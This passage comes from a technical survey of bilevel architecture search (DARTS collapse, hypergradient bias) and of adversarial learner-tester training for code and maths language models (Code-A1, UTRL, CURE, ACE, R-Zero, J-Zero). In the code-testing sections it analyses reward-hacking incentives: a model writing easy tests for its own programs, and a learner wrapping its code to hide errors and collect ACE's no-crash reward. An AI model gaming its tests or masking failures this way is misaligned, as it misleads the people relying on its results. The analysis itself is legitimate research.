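Take the inner loss $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$. Training makes $w$ equal to $a$, so raising $a$ by 1 raises the finished weight by 1. Now take one step of size 0.025, the initial learning rate that Du and colleagues used for the tester's encoder and task model:

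$$w'=w-0.025\,(w-a)=0.975\,w+0.025\,a$$

Raising $a$ by 1 now raises the result by only 0.025, a fortieth of the true response. After $K$ steps, the response is $1-0.975^K$, which is 22% of the true response after ten steps and 90% after 91.

An error of this size can reverse the direction of the search. Suppose the test loss is $w-0.2a$. With finished weights it equals $0.8a$, so the search should lower $a$. But the one-step slope is $-0.2+0.025=-0.175$, so gradient descent raises it. In the small DARTS example from earlier, where the best design is $\alpha=1$, a step of 0.025 makes the search stop at about $\alpha=1.905$. The validation loss there is 0.82, not much better than the loss of 1 from ignoring the indirect part altogether. The slope stays wrong even though the weights catch up with the design between updates.

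The shrinkage weakens LPT's meaningfulness term most, because that term acts only through the indirect part. This shrinkage isn't uniform, so tuning $\lambda$ can't fully make up for it. Du and colleagues lowered the tester's learning rate during the search, so if $\xi$ was lowered with it, the protection against bad tests gradually weakened.

The error also depends on curvature. If the inner loss is $\tfrac12h(w-a)^2$, with curvature $h$, the true response is still 1, but the one-step response is $0.025h$, which is 0.25 when $h$ is 10 and 0.0025 when $h$ is 0.1. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) show in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that estimates using more steps have the same bias and mostly leave out how the weights respond in flat directions.

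### Short-horizon bias

A choice that gives the best result after a few steps may give a poor one in the end. Wu, Ren and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), with the learning rate as the outer variable. Their model problem resembles a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, where every measurement of the slope is noisy. With a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides. Cutting the rate reduces the bouncing and immediately lowers the loss, but progress along the floor almost stops.

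Wu and colleagues ran 250 training steps in a valley of this kind with 1,000 dimensions. Choosing the learning rate and momentum that were best for the next step alone gave a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings gave 42.19, and a schedule tuned for the final loss gave 4.25. That schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steep directions hardly fell. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. When they removed the noise, choosing the settings one step at a time matched the best schedule.

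Looking 100 steps ahead didn't solve the problem either. An experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared a schedule tuned for the loss after 100 steps with one tuned for the loss after 20,000. By step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with the first schedule than with the second.

These results don't transfer directly to LPT, which tunes an architecture. A learning rate mostly affects how training reaches its end point, while an architecture changes the end point. Vicol and colleagues note that short-sighted tuning has often worked for regularisation settings, which also change the end point. Still, a one-step search will tend to favour an operation that helps immediately over a convolution that needs thousands of steps to become useful.

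### When training has many possible results

The formula for the hypergradient assumes that training can end in only one place, but a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. Suppose the training loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-a)^2$ and $a=1$. Gradient descent ends at $(0.5,0.5)$ if it starts from $(0,0)$, and at $(2,-1)$ if it starts from $(3,0)$. Both solutions have a training loss of zero, but they could score very differently on a test. The loss is flat along the line of solutions, so the Hessian has no inverse and there is no single value for how the weights change with $a$.

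The result then depends on where training starts. A cold-start method resets the weights to the same initial values after every outer change. DARTS and LPT use a warm start, continuing from the current weights. Vicol and colleagues show that warm-started weights can retain information from outer settings the search no longer uses.

In their experiments, the outer search designed a tiny artificial training set to train a simple classifier to recognise real pictures. Sometimes the set was a single picture with a label divided among several classes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent on the real pictures after training on one artificial picture.

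| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 | 33.2 | 17.6 |
| Warm start | 90.8 | 88.2 | 50.3 |
| Warm start, then retrained on the final picture | 12.9 | 7.0 | 10.2 |

The warm-started classifier did well because it learned from every version of the picture and its label as they changed. Retraining it on the final version alone gave an accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing.

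LPT also discards its warm-started weights and retrains, which would hurt performance if its search had chosen an architecture that works well only with those weights. The damage should be less extreme than with the artificial picture, because an architecture doesn't have to contain all the training data. Vicol and colleagues list architecture search among the problems with many inner solutions but didn't experiment on it. They also mention an earlier study of tuning noise levels and weight penalties, in which retraining from scratch improved the results.

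### Collapse in architecture search

Long DARTS searches often fail in a similar way, by filling the network with skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged and have no weights to train. The search network's validation loss keeps falling, but the final network does badly after retraining. Architecture search researchers call this slide into poor designs "collapse".

Zela and colleagues produced this failure on three datasets with four reduced sets of operations. They also built a space of only 81 architectures and evaluated every one beforehand. In that space, DARTS came close to the best architecture, then moved to worse ones after about 40 passes through the data. The search network's validation error did not reflect this decline. LPT's CIFAR searches last 50 passes, which is longer than DARTS took to start getting worse in this test.

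The table gives test errors in percent for some of the reduced sets. For each entry, Zela and colleagues ran four searches and kept the architecture that did best in a short validation run.

| Available operations | Dataset | DARTS | DARTS, stopped early | DARTS, varied weight penalties | Random search, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, skip | CIFAR-10 | 4.85 | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.66 |
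| Convolution, skip | CIFAR-100 | 26.05 | 23.25 | 22.24 | 21.21 |
| Convolution, skip, no connection | CIFAR-10 | 3.34 | 2.74 | 2.51 | 2.95 |
| Convolution, skip, no connection | CIFAR-100 | 28.90 | 23.73 | 23.99 | 23.75 |
| Convolution, noise | CIFAR-10 | 7.20 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 8.07 |
| Convolution, noise | CIFAR-100 | 22.85 | 21.26 | 21.94 | 28.19 |

The noise operation replaces its input with random numbers, so a good search should never select it. In one CIFAR-10 search, DARTS selected it for five of the eight operations in a cell.

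#### Sharp curvature

Zela and colleagues connect collapse with how sharply the validation loss curves as the architecture numbers change. They measured the curvature in the steepest direction, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for those numbers. Across 24 architectures from one reduced set on CIFAR-10, it correlated with the final test error (0.867). *μDARTS* (2021) also reports that this curvature keeps rising during an ordinary DARTS search.

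High curvature could do harm at the end of the search, when DARTS replaces each blend of operations with a single operation. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, moving a distance $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12h\delta^2$. A replacement that moves the architecture the same distance therefore raises the loss five times as much at a curvature of 1.0 as at 0.2.

The early-stopping rule in the table ends the search when the curvature has risen by more than a third over five passes, then goes back to the architecture from before the rise. Regularising the search network more strongly also helped, even though it made that network less accurate. In one reduced set on CIFAR-10, randomly masking parts of the images and the network lowered the search network's validation accuracy from 87.1% to 84.3% but raised the final networks' test accuracy from 95.3% to 96.4%. This casts some doubt on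 LPT's use of the search network's loss on held-out pictures to judge an architecture.

Chu and Zhang (2020), in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, present evidence against using curvature as a warning sign of collapse. They added random noise to the input of skip connections during the search and found an architecture with an error of 2.37% on CIFAR-10. Their good architectures had rather high curvature. So curvature may often accompany collapse without causing it, and a search that stops whenever curvature rises could miss good designs.

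#### An advantage for skip connections

In *DARTS−*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that the search selects skip connections because they make the search network easier to train. The gradient reaching the early layers contains a product with one factor per block, roughly $g+\beta$, where $g$ comes from the block's other operations and $\beta$ is the weight on its skip connection. With ten blocks and $g=0.1$, the product is 2.6 if $\beta=1$ but only 0.006 if $\beta=0.5$. Raising $\beta$ can therefore help the search network even when a convolution would work better in the final network.

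When the skip connections in an ordinary ResNet-50 were given adjustable weights, training moved these weights towards 1 whether they started at 0, 0.5 or 1. DARTS− therefore adds an extra skip connection everywhere, with a weight that starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of the search. The extra connection keeps the gradients flowing, so the candidate skip connection is judged on its usefulness to the final network.

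A more drastic experiment supports this explanation. Li, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Robustness, Efficiency, and Diversity of Differentiable Architecture Search*, removed skip connections from the search and put them back before the final training. Over five runs, the results stayed stable as the searches got longer. In ordinary DARTS, the test error closely followed the share of skip connections. But skip connections can't be the whole explanation, because DARTS also chose badly from the set with the noise operation, which had no skip connections.

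#### Searching for too long

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue in *DARTS+* that the underlying problem is overfitting. Their search network reached 99% accuracy on its training data, compared with 88% on validation data for CIFAR-10 and 60% for CIFAR-100. They reason that the later cells fit the training pictures too closely, so the validation loss improves if those cells pass on features from earlier ones.

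When cells at different depths could have different designs, the search mostly chose convolutions for the first cells and skip connections for the last ones. Ordinary DARTS gives all these cells the same design, so a preference for skip connections in the last cells spreads to the rest. DARTS+ stops the search once a cell that keeps the image's resolution has two skip connections. An alternative rule stops it when the ranking of the trainable operations hasn't changed for ten passes.

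Liang and colleagues say that changing the learning rate, the data split or the regularisation only postpones collapse. Zela and colleagues' stronger regularisation worked well within an ordinary search, so postponing collapse may be enough in practice.

#### The nested form itself

Hou, Jin and Chen (2021), in *Single-DARTS*, attribute the skip connection's lead over convolutions to the use of separate data for the weights and the architecture. A convolution starts with random weights, so it is worse than a skip connection at first. It can catch up only if the search rewards it for learning. In their simplified analysis, that reward depends on the product of a gradient from the training pictures and a gradient from the validation pictures. They treat the two gradients as independent, so the product averages about zero. The skip connection stays ahead, and the softmax formula then widens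 its lead.

They fix this by updating the weights and the architecture together on the same pictures. Each picture's gradient is then multiplied by itself, which always gives a positive contribution, so the search rewards the convolution for learning. On NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 architectures with known accuracies, this method found nearly the best designs, with no variation between runs.

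The independence assumption is too strong, though. If training gradients were unrelated to validation gradients, training on one set of pictures would never help with another. Hou and colleagues accept that the approximation fails after enough training, so the argument applies mainly to early training. They also acknowledge that the original DARTS paper reported worse results with shared data and attributed them to overfitting. LPT couldn't simply adopt the remedy, because it tests an architecture on pictures that the weights haven't learned.

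These explanations can all be partly right. Overfitted weights could make the search more likely to select skip connections, and the resulting designs could lie where the loss is sharply curved. The evidence is strongest that skip connections cause the usual kind of collapse, because removing them from the search stopped the decline.

### LPT combined with the remedies

Du and colleagues combined LPT with P-DARTS and PC-DARTS as well as DARTS− and DARTS+. According to Liang and colleagues, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS also limit collapse. P-DARTS searches for 25 passes instead of 50 and cuts the number of skip connections to two. PC-DARTS converges slowly enough that stopping after 50 passes counts as stopping early.

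LPT lowered the CIFAR-100 error with all four methods, so it probably does more than repair badly collapsed searches. But with the smaller tester, the error fell by 1.41 and 1.11 percentage points for the two versions of plain DARTS, and by only 0.69 for DARTS− and 0.53 for DARTS+. The larger gains for plain DARTS would be expected if LPT helped partly by reducing collapse, although they could have other causes.

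Zela and colleagues' results give another reason to suspect this. They include the 20.58% error on CIFAR-100 that Du and colleagues copied as LPT's baseline for second-order DARTS. Varying the weight penalties cut that error to 18.01% without any tester, while LPT with the same search reached 18.40% at best. The comparison is rough because Zela and colleagues describe final CIFAR-100 networks with 8 cells, while LPT's had 20. If the baseline came from smaller networks, LPT's improvement would look larger than it was, but Du and colleagues' own run of first-order DARTS gave almost the same error as the baseline.

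The combined runs can't show whether a tester makes collapse more or less likely, because DARTS+ may stop the search before prolonged training of the learner against the tester could cause problems. Researchers could test this by running plain DARTS with and without LPT for 50, 100 and 200 passes, counting the skip connections and retraining the architecture from each stage.

### What theory covers

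A few theoretical results cover problems that are both nested and minimax. Zhang and Yuan list four earlier papers on the arrangement LPT uses, in which the minimax problem is the outer one.

Hu and co-authors' 2021 method updates everything in a single loop and reaches a point where the slopes are below $\varepsilon$ after a number of evaluations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. This matches the best possible rate for ordinary training with noisy gradients and a nonconvex loss, but making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller still multiplies the guaranteed number of evaluations by 10,000. Their 2022 methods handle many nested problems at once, provided the outer loss is concave for the maximising player.

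Gu and co-authors (2023) studied learning several tasks while protecting performance on the worst one, and bounded how well the result carries over to new data. Yang and co-authors (2024) developed a method that uses only first derivatives, which saves computation and memory.

Zhang and Yuan's own analysis, from April 2026, puts the minimax problem on the inside:

$$\min_x F\big(x,\,y^*(x),\,z^*(x)\big)$$

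where $y^*(x)$ and $z^*(x)$ are the choices at which two opponents settle for a given $x$. This would fit a system whose outer level chose $\lambda$ while the learner and tester played their whole game inside it, but it doesn't apply to LPT itself.

Its approach to generalisation could still be useful. Zhang and Yuan ask how far replacing one example in the data moves the trained variables on average. If the variables hardly move, performance on the validation examples is a good guide to performance on new ones. They derive bounds of this kind for three gradient methods without assuming convexity.

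For the simplest method on convex problems, the paper also bounds how far the result falls short of the best possible one. But its introduction gives two different rates for this bound, $1/m$ and $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of validation examples. With 25,000 examples, these rates differ by a factor of about 158.

The usual assumptions fail even for a network with two weights. Let its output be $w_1w_2$ and the right answer be 1, so that the loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a solution, so training has no unique result. The loss isn't convex either, because $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have zero loss but the point halfway between them has a loss of 1.

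Zhang and Yuan also assume that the loss has a maximum steepness (Lipschitz continuity) and that its slope changes at a limited rate (smoothness). In the two-weight network, the slope for each weight is zero at $(1,1)$ and 1,980 at $(10,10)$, and it keeps growing as the weights increase together. Many real networks also contain units whose slope jumps at zero. Keeping the weights within a fixed range limits the steepness, but the limit may be so large that the resulting bound is useless.

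LPT's tester is another obstacle to applying the convergence results. Its creator affects the validation loss through a trained encoder, so there is no reason to expect the outer loss to be concave in the creator's parameters.

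## What happens when testers write new tests?

A tester that picks from a fixed bank eventually runs out of useful questions. As the learner improves, a growing share of the pictures it still gets wrong are mislabeled. A tester that writes its own questions doesn't have this limit, but something else has to supply the correct answers.

### People as testers

Before language models could write good questions, people wrote them. In dynamic adversarial data collection, paid workers write questions that people can answer but the current model gets wrong. Researchers retrain the model on those questions, and the workers try to fool the new version. In 2021, Kaushik and co-authors compared one round of adversarial collection with ordinary data collection and found that the adversarial data raised accuracy only on adversarial test sets.

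Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few, so they ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. The model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Given a paragraph about the family of the scientist Michael Faraday, one worker fooled the model with the true statement that Faraday had at least nine aunts and uncles. Workers earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model, if other workers agreed on the right answer.

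To keep the project affordable, Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs and collected 550 sentences per round. Two other groups wrote the same number of sentences, one without a model and the other while trying to fool the original model, which never changed.

Eight researchers, including three of the paper's authors, wrote the final test without help from the workers. They wrote 1,000 new sentences about the same paragraphs without looking at a model's answers, and 979 passed a check for clear labels. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate on this test. By round 20, the model trained on the dynamic data was ahead, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2% on the same test.

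The dynamic sentences were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer clues that gave away the label. A model that saw the sentence without the paragraph guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time for dynamic sentences, compared with 75.4% for ordinary ones. Each dynamic sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off, so buying more ordinary data would have helped little.

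The data also helped ALBERT, a different network that the workers had never tried to fool. It reached 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the sentences aimed at the fixed model and 85.8% with the dynamic ones. Slightly more than half of the gain came from giving the workers a model to fool, and the rest from updating that model.

Twenty rounds of adversarial writing improved the original network's handling of new sentences about ten familiar paragraphs, but the gain didn't extend to other texts. After training on any of the three kinds of data, the network was about as accurate on two existing datasets, HANS and MNLI, as it had been before the first round.

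### Code-A1

Programming suits an automatic tester because a computer can check the answers. A unit test consists of an input to a program and the output the program should produce. Each of the 9,688 training problems in *Code-A1* comes with a correct program, which can be run to get the right output for any input the tester invents.

The learner and the tester start as copies of the same language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and then train separately. For each problem, the learner writes eight programs. The tester reads each program and writes eight sets of five tests aimed at its weaknesses, up to 320 tests in all. The system runs every test on the correct program and discards those that crash it or repeat an earlier test. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the system corrects it and keeps the test. The correct program therefore passes every remaining test, so none of them is impossible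 to pass.

In one problem, the program must find all the different sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The learner's program passed all the tests supplied with the problem, but it listed the same three numbers twice if the list contained repeats. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

Code-A1 keeps a store of tests that the learner has failed on each problem, called the Mistake Book. Each failure adds one to a test's count and each pass subtracts one, and a test leaves the store when its count reaches zero. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the share of these stored tests that a program passes, and $P_{\text{new}}$ the share of new tests. The learner's reward is

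$$R_{\text{learner}}=\tfrac12\,(P_{\text{old}}+P_{\text{new}})$$

The tester's reward also depends on $V$, the share of its tests that were valid as written, with the right output:

$$R_{\text{tester}}=\tfrac12\,V+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,(P_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{new}}+1)$$

The second part rewards tests that are harder for the program than the stored ones. While the store is empty, $1-P_{\text{new}}$ replaces this part, and the learner's reward is just $P_{\text{new}}$.

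Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests. The table shows what the tester would earn for four sets of new ones.

| New tests | $V$ | $P_{\text{new}}$ | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all outputs right | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Harder, one output in five wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Very hard, all outputs right | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Very hard, all outputs wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The tester earns a reward for a hard test only if it can work out the answer. This limits the difficulty to roughly what the tester can solve, but the reward is still highest when the learner fails every time. The learnability score used for mazes is instead highest for tests that the learner passes about half the time.

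The learner and tester can end up repeating the same cycle if the learner forgets old lessons while adapting to the latest tests. The store is meant to prevent that forgetting. But training lasted only 111 steps, about three passes through the problems, and the store was empty during the first pass, so it could affect each problem only about twice.

#### Results

The researchers measured the learner's accuracy on three public benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, which the tester did not help write. The figures are averages, in percent, over 32 attempts per problem. In the self-play version, one model writes both the programs and the tests.

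| Model size | Before training | Supplied tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on any reasonable tests. Code-A1 scores between 0.35 and 1.01 points higher than training on the supplied tests, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so the lead at 7 billion parameters could be luck. The paper describes the supplied tests as human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, which is described as a synthetic dataset, so a language model may have written some or all of these tests too.

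On a separate benchmark for testers, Code-A1's tests had the right answer more often than those from self-play, but caught slightly fewer of the planted bugs. At 7 billion parameters, with five samples, Code-A1's tests were correct 37.2% of the time and caught 53.1% of the bugs, compared with 35.1% and 55.6% for self-play. The pattern was the same at the two smaller sizes. Compared with self-play, training against an opponent seems to have made the tester more accurate but not better at finding bugs.

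The ablations used the smallest model. The last column multiplies the share of correct tests by the share of bugs caught.

| Version | Learner | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Tester can't see the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| No store of past failures | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Tester doesn't predict outputs | 56.59 | 2.43 |

Code-A1 scores below the 56.23% reached with the supplied tests if the tester can't see the program or if the store is removed. Two models with opposite aims therefore aren't enough to beat a fixed set of tests. The balance in the tester's reward also matters. When the tester wasn't rewarded for validity, its score fell to 3.94 and training became unstable. When it was rewarded only for validity, it settled on trivial tests.

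In another experiment, the researchers had the fully trained tester write one fixed set of tests and trained a new learner on it. This learner scored 56.75%, only 0.20 points below the learner whose tests had changed throughout training. A learner trained on a fixed set from the untrained tester scored 55.40%. So nearly all of the benefit came from having a well-trained tester rather than from adapting the tests to the learner during training.

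#### Why use two models?

*Code-A1* argues that a single model playing both parts could cheat by writing easy tests for its own programs. Its reward formulas show how. On a new problem with an empty store, the two rewards add up to

$$P_{\text{new}}+\tfrac12V+\tfrac12\,(1-P_{\text{new}})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12V+\tfrac12P_{\text{new}}$$

The total rises with $P_{\text{new}}$, so a model that received both rewards would earn more by writing easy tests. To prevent this, the self-play version hides the program from the model while it writes tests, which removes the feature that helped Code-A1 most.

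The paper has no run in which a single model could see its own programs, so it doesn't show that this cheating happens. The incentive to cheat might also be weaker than the sum suggests, because GRPO can score each set of tests with the tester's reward alone. Easy tests then get a lower reward than hard ones, even if the same model wrote the program.

### Who supplies the correct answer?

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, also train separate models and check the tests against a correct program. Unlike Code-A1, their method, UTRL, shows the tester only the problem and throws away tests with wrong outputs instead of correcting them.

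UTRL rewards the tester for the share of the learner's programs that fail at least one valid test. If a set of tests catches four programs out of six, the reward is 0.667. A program that fails one test in five counts as fully caught, whereas Code-A1 would give the tester only a fifth of the credit. UTRL therefore encourages sets of tests that cover different mistakes. A second reward, for validity, divides the number of valid tests by a required minimum if the tester writes fewer tests than the minimum. With a minimum of ten, a single trivial test would earn 0.1 instead of 1.

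Lee and colleagues evaluated the tester on competitive programming problems from TACO, an existing collection, by using its tests to choose the best of several candidate programs. The trained tester's tests raised accuracy 3.1 times as much as tests from the same 4-billion-parameter model before training. The learner did about as well as one trained on TACO-style reference tests, so the generated tests could replace the reference tests but didn't clearly improve on them.

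In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train one model as both learner and tester, without giving it correct programs. Their method, CURE, still needs a set of correct tests for each problem, and it treats a program as correct if it passes them all. If the model writes 16 programs and ten are correct, a new test earns a positive reward when it accepts all ten and rejects some of the other six.

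| New test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts the ten correct programs, catches four of the six wrong ones | +4 |
| Accepts everything | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 |
| Rejects a correct program, accepts five wrong ones | −5 |

This gives the tester no reason to write trivial or impossible tests. But CURE rewards the programs only for passing the supplied tests, so the new tests don't directly train the learner. They can help the learner only because the same model writes both the programs and the tests. Across five benchmarks, which the tester didn't write, accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 points for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Much of that gain could have come from ordinary training on the supplied tests.

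Another experiment is better evidence that the generated tests are useful. Wang and colleagues trained another model with tests written by a trained 4-billion-parameter tester, and the results were comparable to training with the supplied tests. However, the tester didn't change during this training.

*Code-A1* also reports that its 3-billion-parameter model beats CURE's 7-billion-parameter one, 66.15% to 64.33%, but acknowledges that the two started from different models. Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter starting model already scores 68.35% without any of this training, so the comparison shows little about the two methods.

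In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), the tester writes only inputs, so it doesn't need to predict outputs. It succeeds if an input makes some of the learner's programs crash or run too long. The system discards inputs that make every program fail, since they may break the rules of the problem. This method can't detect a program that runs normally but prints the wrong answer, so ACE also uses supplied tests. A program enters the learner's training data only if it passes at least 80% of the supplied tests and runs on at least 30% of the tester's inputs without crashing or timing out.

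| Method | Models | What the tester writes | Source of correct answers | Do the new tests train the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Two | Inputs and outputs, after reading the program | A correct program | Yes |
| UTRL | Two | Inputs and outputs | A correct program | Yes |
| CURE | One | Inputs and outputs | Supplied tests | Not directly |
| ACE | One | Inputs only | Supplied tests | Yes, by filtering its programs |

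Every method in the table relies on answers from an outside source. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes this point about CURE, which trains without correct programs but needs correct tests.

ACE improved a 4-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks that the tester didn't write. First-attempt accuracy rose from 25.6% to 35.8% on MBPP, from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench, and from 41.7% to 46.7% on problems held out from CodeContests, the source of its training problems.

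ACE also includes the control that LPT lacked, a tester that isn't trained to find failures. On CodeContests, the full method scored 34.8% and the version with random tests scored 30.7%. This 4.1-point gap is uncertain evidence that purposeful tests help, because the paper's results seem inconsistent. Its main results give 46.7%, not 34.8%, for what appears to be the same model on the same benchmark. Another version, which used the adversarial tester without training it, scored 24.9%. That is 5.8 points below the version with random tests, so the two untrained testers differ by more than the full method and the random-test version do.

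The learner can also exploit ACE's reward for not crashing. Python programs can catch their own errors and keep running, so the learner could wrap its code in a block that hides every failure. ACE lists this as a risk for future work to address.

### R-Zero

*Absolute Zero* (2025) is limited to programming tasks, which a model can invent and a computer can check. A maths problem written in words usually has no program that supplies the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the learner's own answers as a guide.

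They start with two copies of a language model. The tester, which they call the challenger, invents a maths problem, and the learner answers it ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the tester's reward is

$$r=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

The tester's reward is 1 if five of the learner's ten attempts agree, and 0.2 if nine agree or all ten differ. The tester loses part of its reward for writing near-copies of the same problem. If a quarter of a batch uses very similar wording, each of those problems loses 0.25.

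After five training steps, the tester stops changing and writes 8,000 problems. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the learner's ten answers agree. The learner then trains on them for 15 steps with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The results below come from three rounds of this process.

The learner can improve this way because its most common answer is right more often than a single answer. Suppose it solves a problem 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. The right answer will then usually be the most common of the ten, and training will make it even more common. But if the learner makes the same mistake in half of its attempts, that mistake will usually become the pseudo-label, and training will reinforce it.

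The reward measures how much the learner's answers agree, not how often they are correct, although it resembles learnability. A problem with two reasonable readings could split the answers evenly and earn the tester the maximum reward. Huang and colleagues' filter removes problems with very little agreement, many of which are badly posed, but it would keep this one.

#### Early gains

The summary of R-Zero reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning, but the paper's results tables give gains of 7.36 and 4.81. The figures below come from those tables. They are average scores, in percent, on seven mathematics and three general reasoning benchmarks, all existing ones that the tester didn't write.

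| Model and subject | Before training | Untrained tester | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.57 | 45.01 | 46.42 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 26.34 | 28.52 | 29.33 | 31.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 48.64 | 52.10 | 52.68 | 53.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 31.98 | 31.29 | 34.40 | 34.50 |

The second column shows the scores of learners that practised on problems from an untrained tester. That practice accounts for a third of the smaller model's gain in mathematics and about two-thirds of the larger model's, which leaves 1.62 points of the larger model's gain for training the tester to write harder problems. The gains in general reasoning are notable because the tester wrote only maths problems.

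R-Zero also came close to training on human-labelled problems, which gave the smaller model an average of 50.55% in mathematics, 0.62 points more than R-Zero. When Huang and colleagues trained with R-Zero first and then with the human-labelled data, the result was 2.35 points better than with the human-labelled data alone.

Two of the safeguards improved the results. In the experiment that tested them, the full method averaged 49.07% in mathematics, compared with 45.76% without the penalty for repetition and 47.35% without the filter. Without the filter, general reasoning also fell almost to its starting level.

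Huang and colleagues also checked whether the tests get harder, which LPT's experiments did not. They kept the learner from the first round and gave it 200 problems from each of the three rounds, with GPT-4o supplying the reference answers. The learner solved 59% of the problems from the first round, 53% from the second and 47% from the third. Some of this fall could come from badly posed problems or GPT-4o's mistakes, but it is what one would expect if the tester were learning to write harder problems.

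R-Zero also compares using one model as both learner and tester with using two separate models. After the first round, the mathematics score was 47.31% with one model and 48.06% with two. The pseudo-labels were right 63.4% of the time with one model and 71.0% with two. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Even with two models, the gains eventually reversed as training continued.

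### J-Zero

Agreement between answers doesn't help when the task is to write a story or give advice, because two good answers can have almost nothing in common. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, a judge, which scores every answer between 0 and 1.

In J-Zero, the learner trains to raise its score, and the tester's reward is 1 minus the learner's average score, with a deduction for repetition. The same kind of reward leads maze designers to wall off the goal, and the tester could earn it by writing requests that nobody can answer well. J-Zero limits the damage by training the learner on the requests where the judge's scores vary most between attempts, which excludes requests that always get terrible answers.

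A fixed judge can teach the learner only the distinctions it already makes, so J-Zero trains the judge as well. This requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Chu and colleagues get them from the way the system produces the answers, without asking the judge:

- The learner's answer should beat the tester's answer to the same task, because only the learner trains to answer well.
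- An answer assembled from smaller parts should beat one that the learner writes in a single attempt. The tester splits the task up, the learner answers each part and the tester combines the results.

Training then raises the judge's score for the supposedly better answer relative to the other one.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8. It picked the learner's answer over the tester's 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21.1% of their comparisons in the first round and fewer than half until the fourth. If Claude's choices were right, most of those early pairs taught the judge the wrong preference. Later, the assembled answers won 70% to 80% of the time.

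The table gives average scores on outside benchmarks, eleven with checkable answers and three with open-ended tasks. All the models started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero, fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero, full | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method also beat R-Zero by 3.56 points on checkable tasks and 7.87 on open-ended ones. With the smaller model, it kept improving for ten rounds, while the version with a fixed judge levelled off after about three.

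Even so, the fixed judge accounts for most of the improvement, 7.81 of the 9.47 points on checkable tasks and 6.79 of the 11.23 on open-ended ones. The judge is a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which its developers had already trained on a large collection of preferences between answers. Much of what the learner gains may therefore be knowledge the judge already had, although J-Zero describes itself as learning from "zero data".

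The benchmarks are independent of the tester, but Chu and colleagues also used them to decide when to stop training. They stopped when the average on either kind of task began to fall and kept the version from just before the drop. This favours lucky scores, though they used the same rule for R-Zero. The open-ended scores need extra caution because language models also grade those benchmarks. A learner trained to score well with one model may pick up habits that raise its scores with another without making its answers more useful to readers.

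## Why do self-written tests get worse over the rounds?

R-Zero improves a model for a few rounds and then makes it worse. *Questioning the Questions*, an October replication by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average on seven maths benchmarks rose from 46.17% to a peak of 49.10% in round three, then fell to 34.60% by round ten, 11.57 points below its starting score. Two of the researchers who developed R-Zero worked on the replication, so an error in reproducing the method is unlikely to explain the decline.

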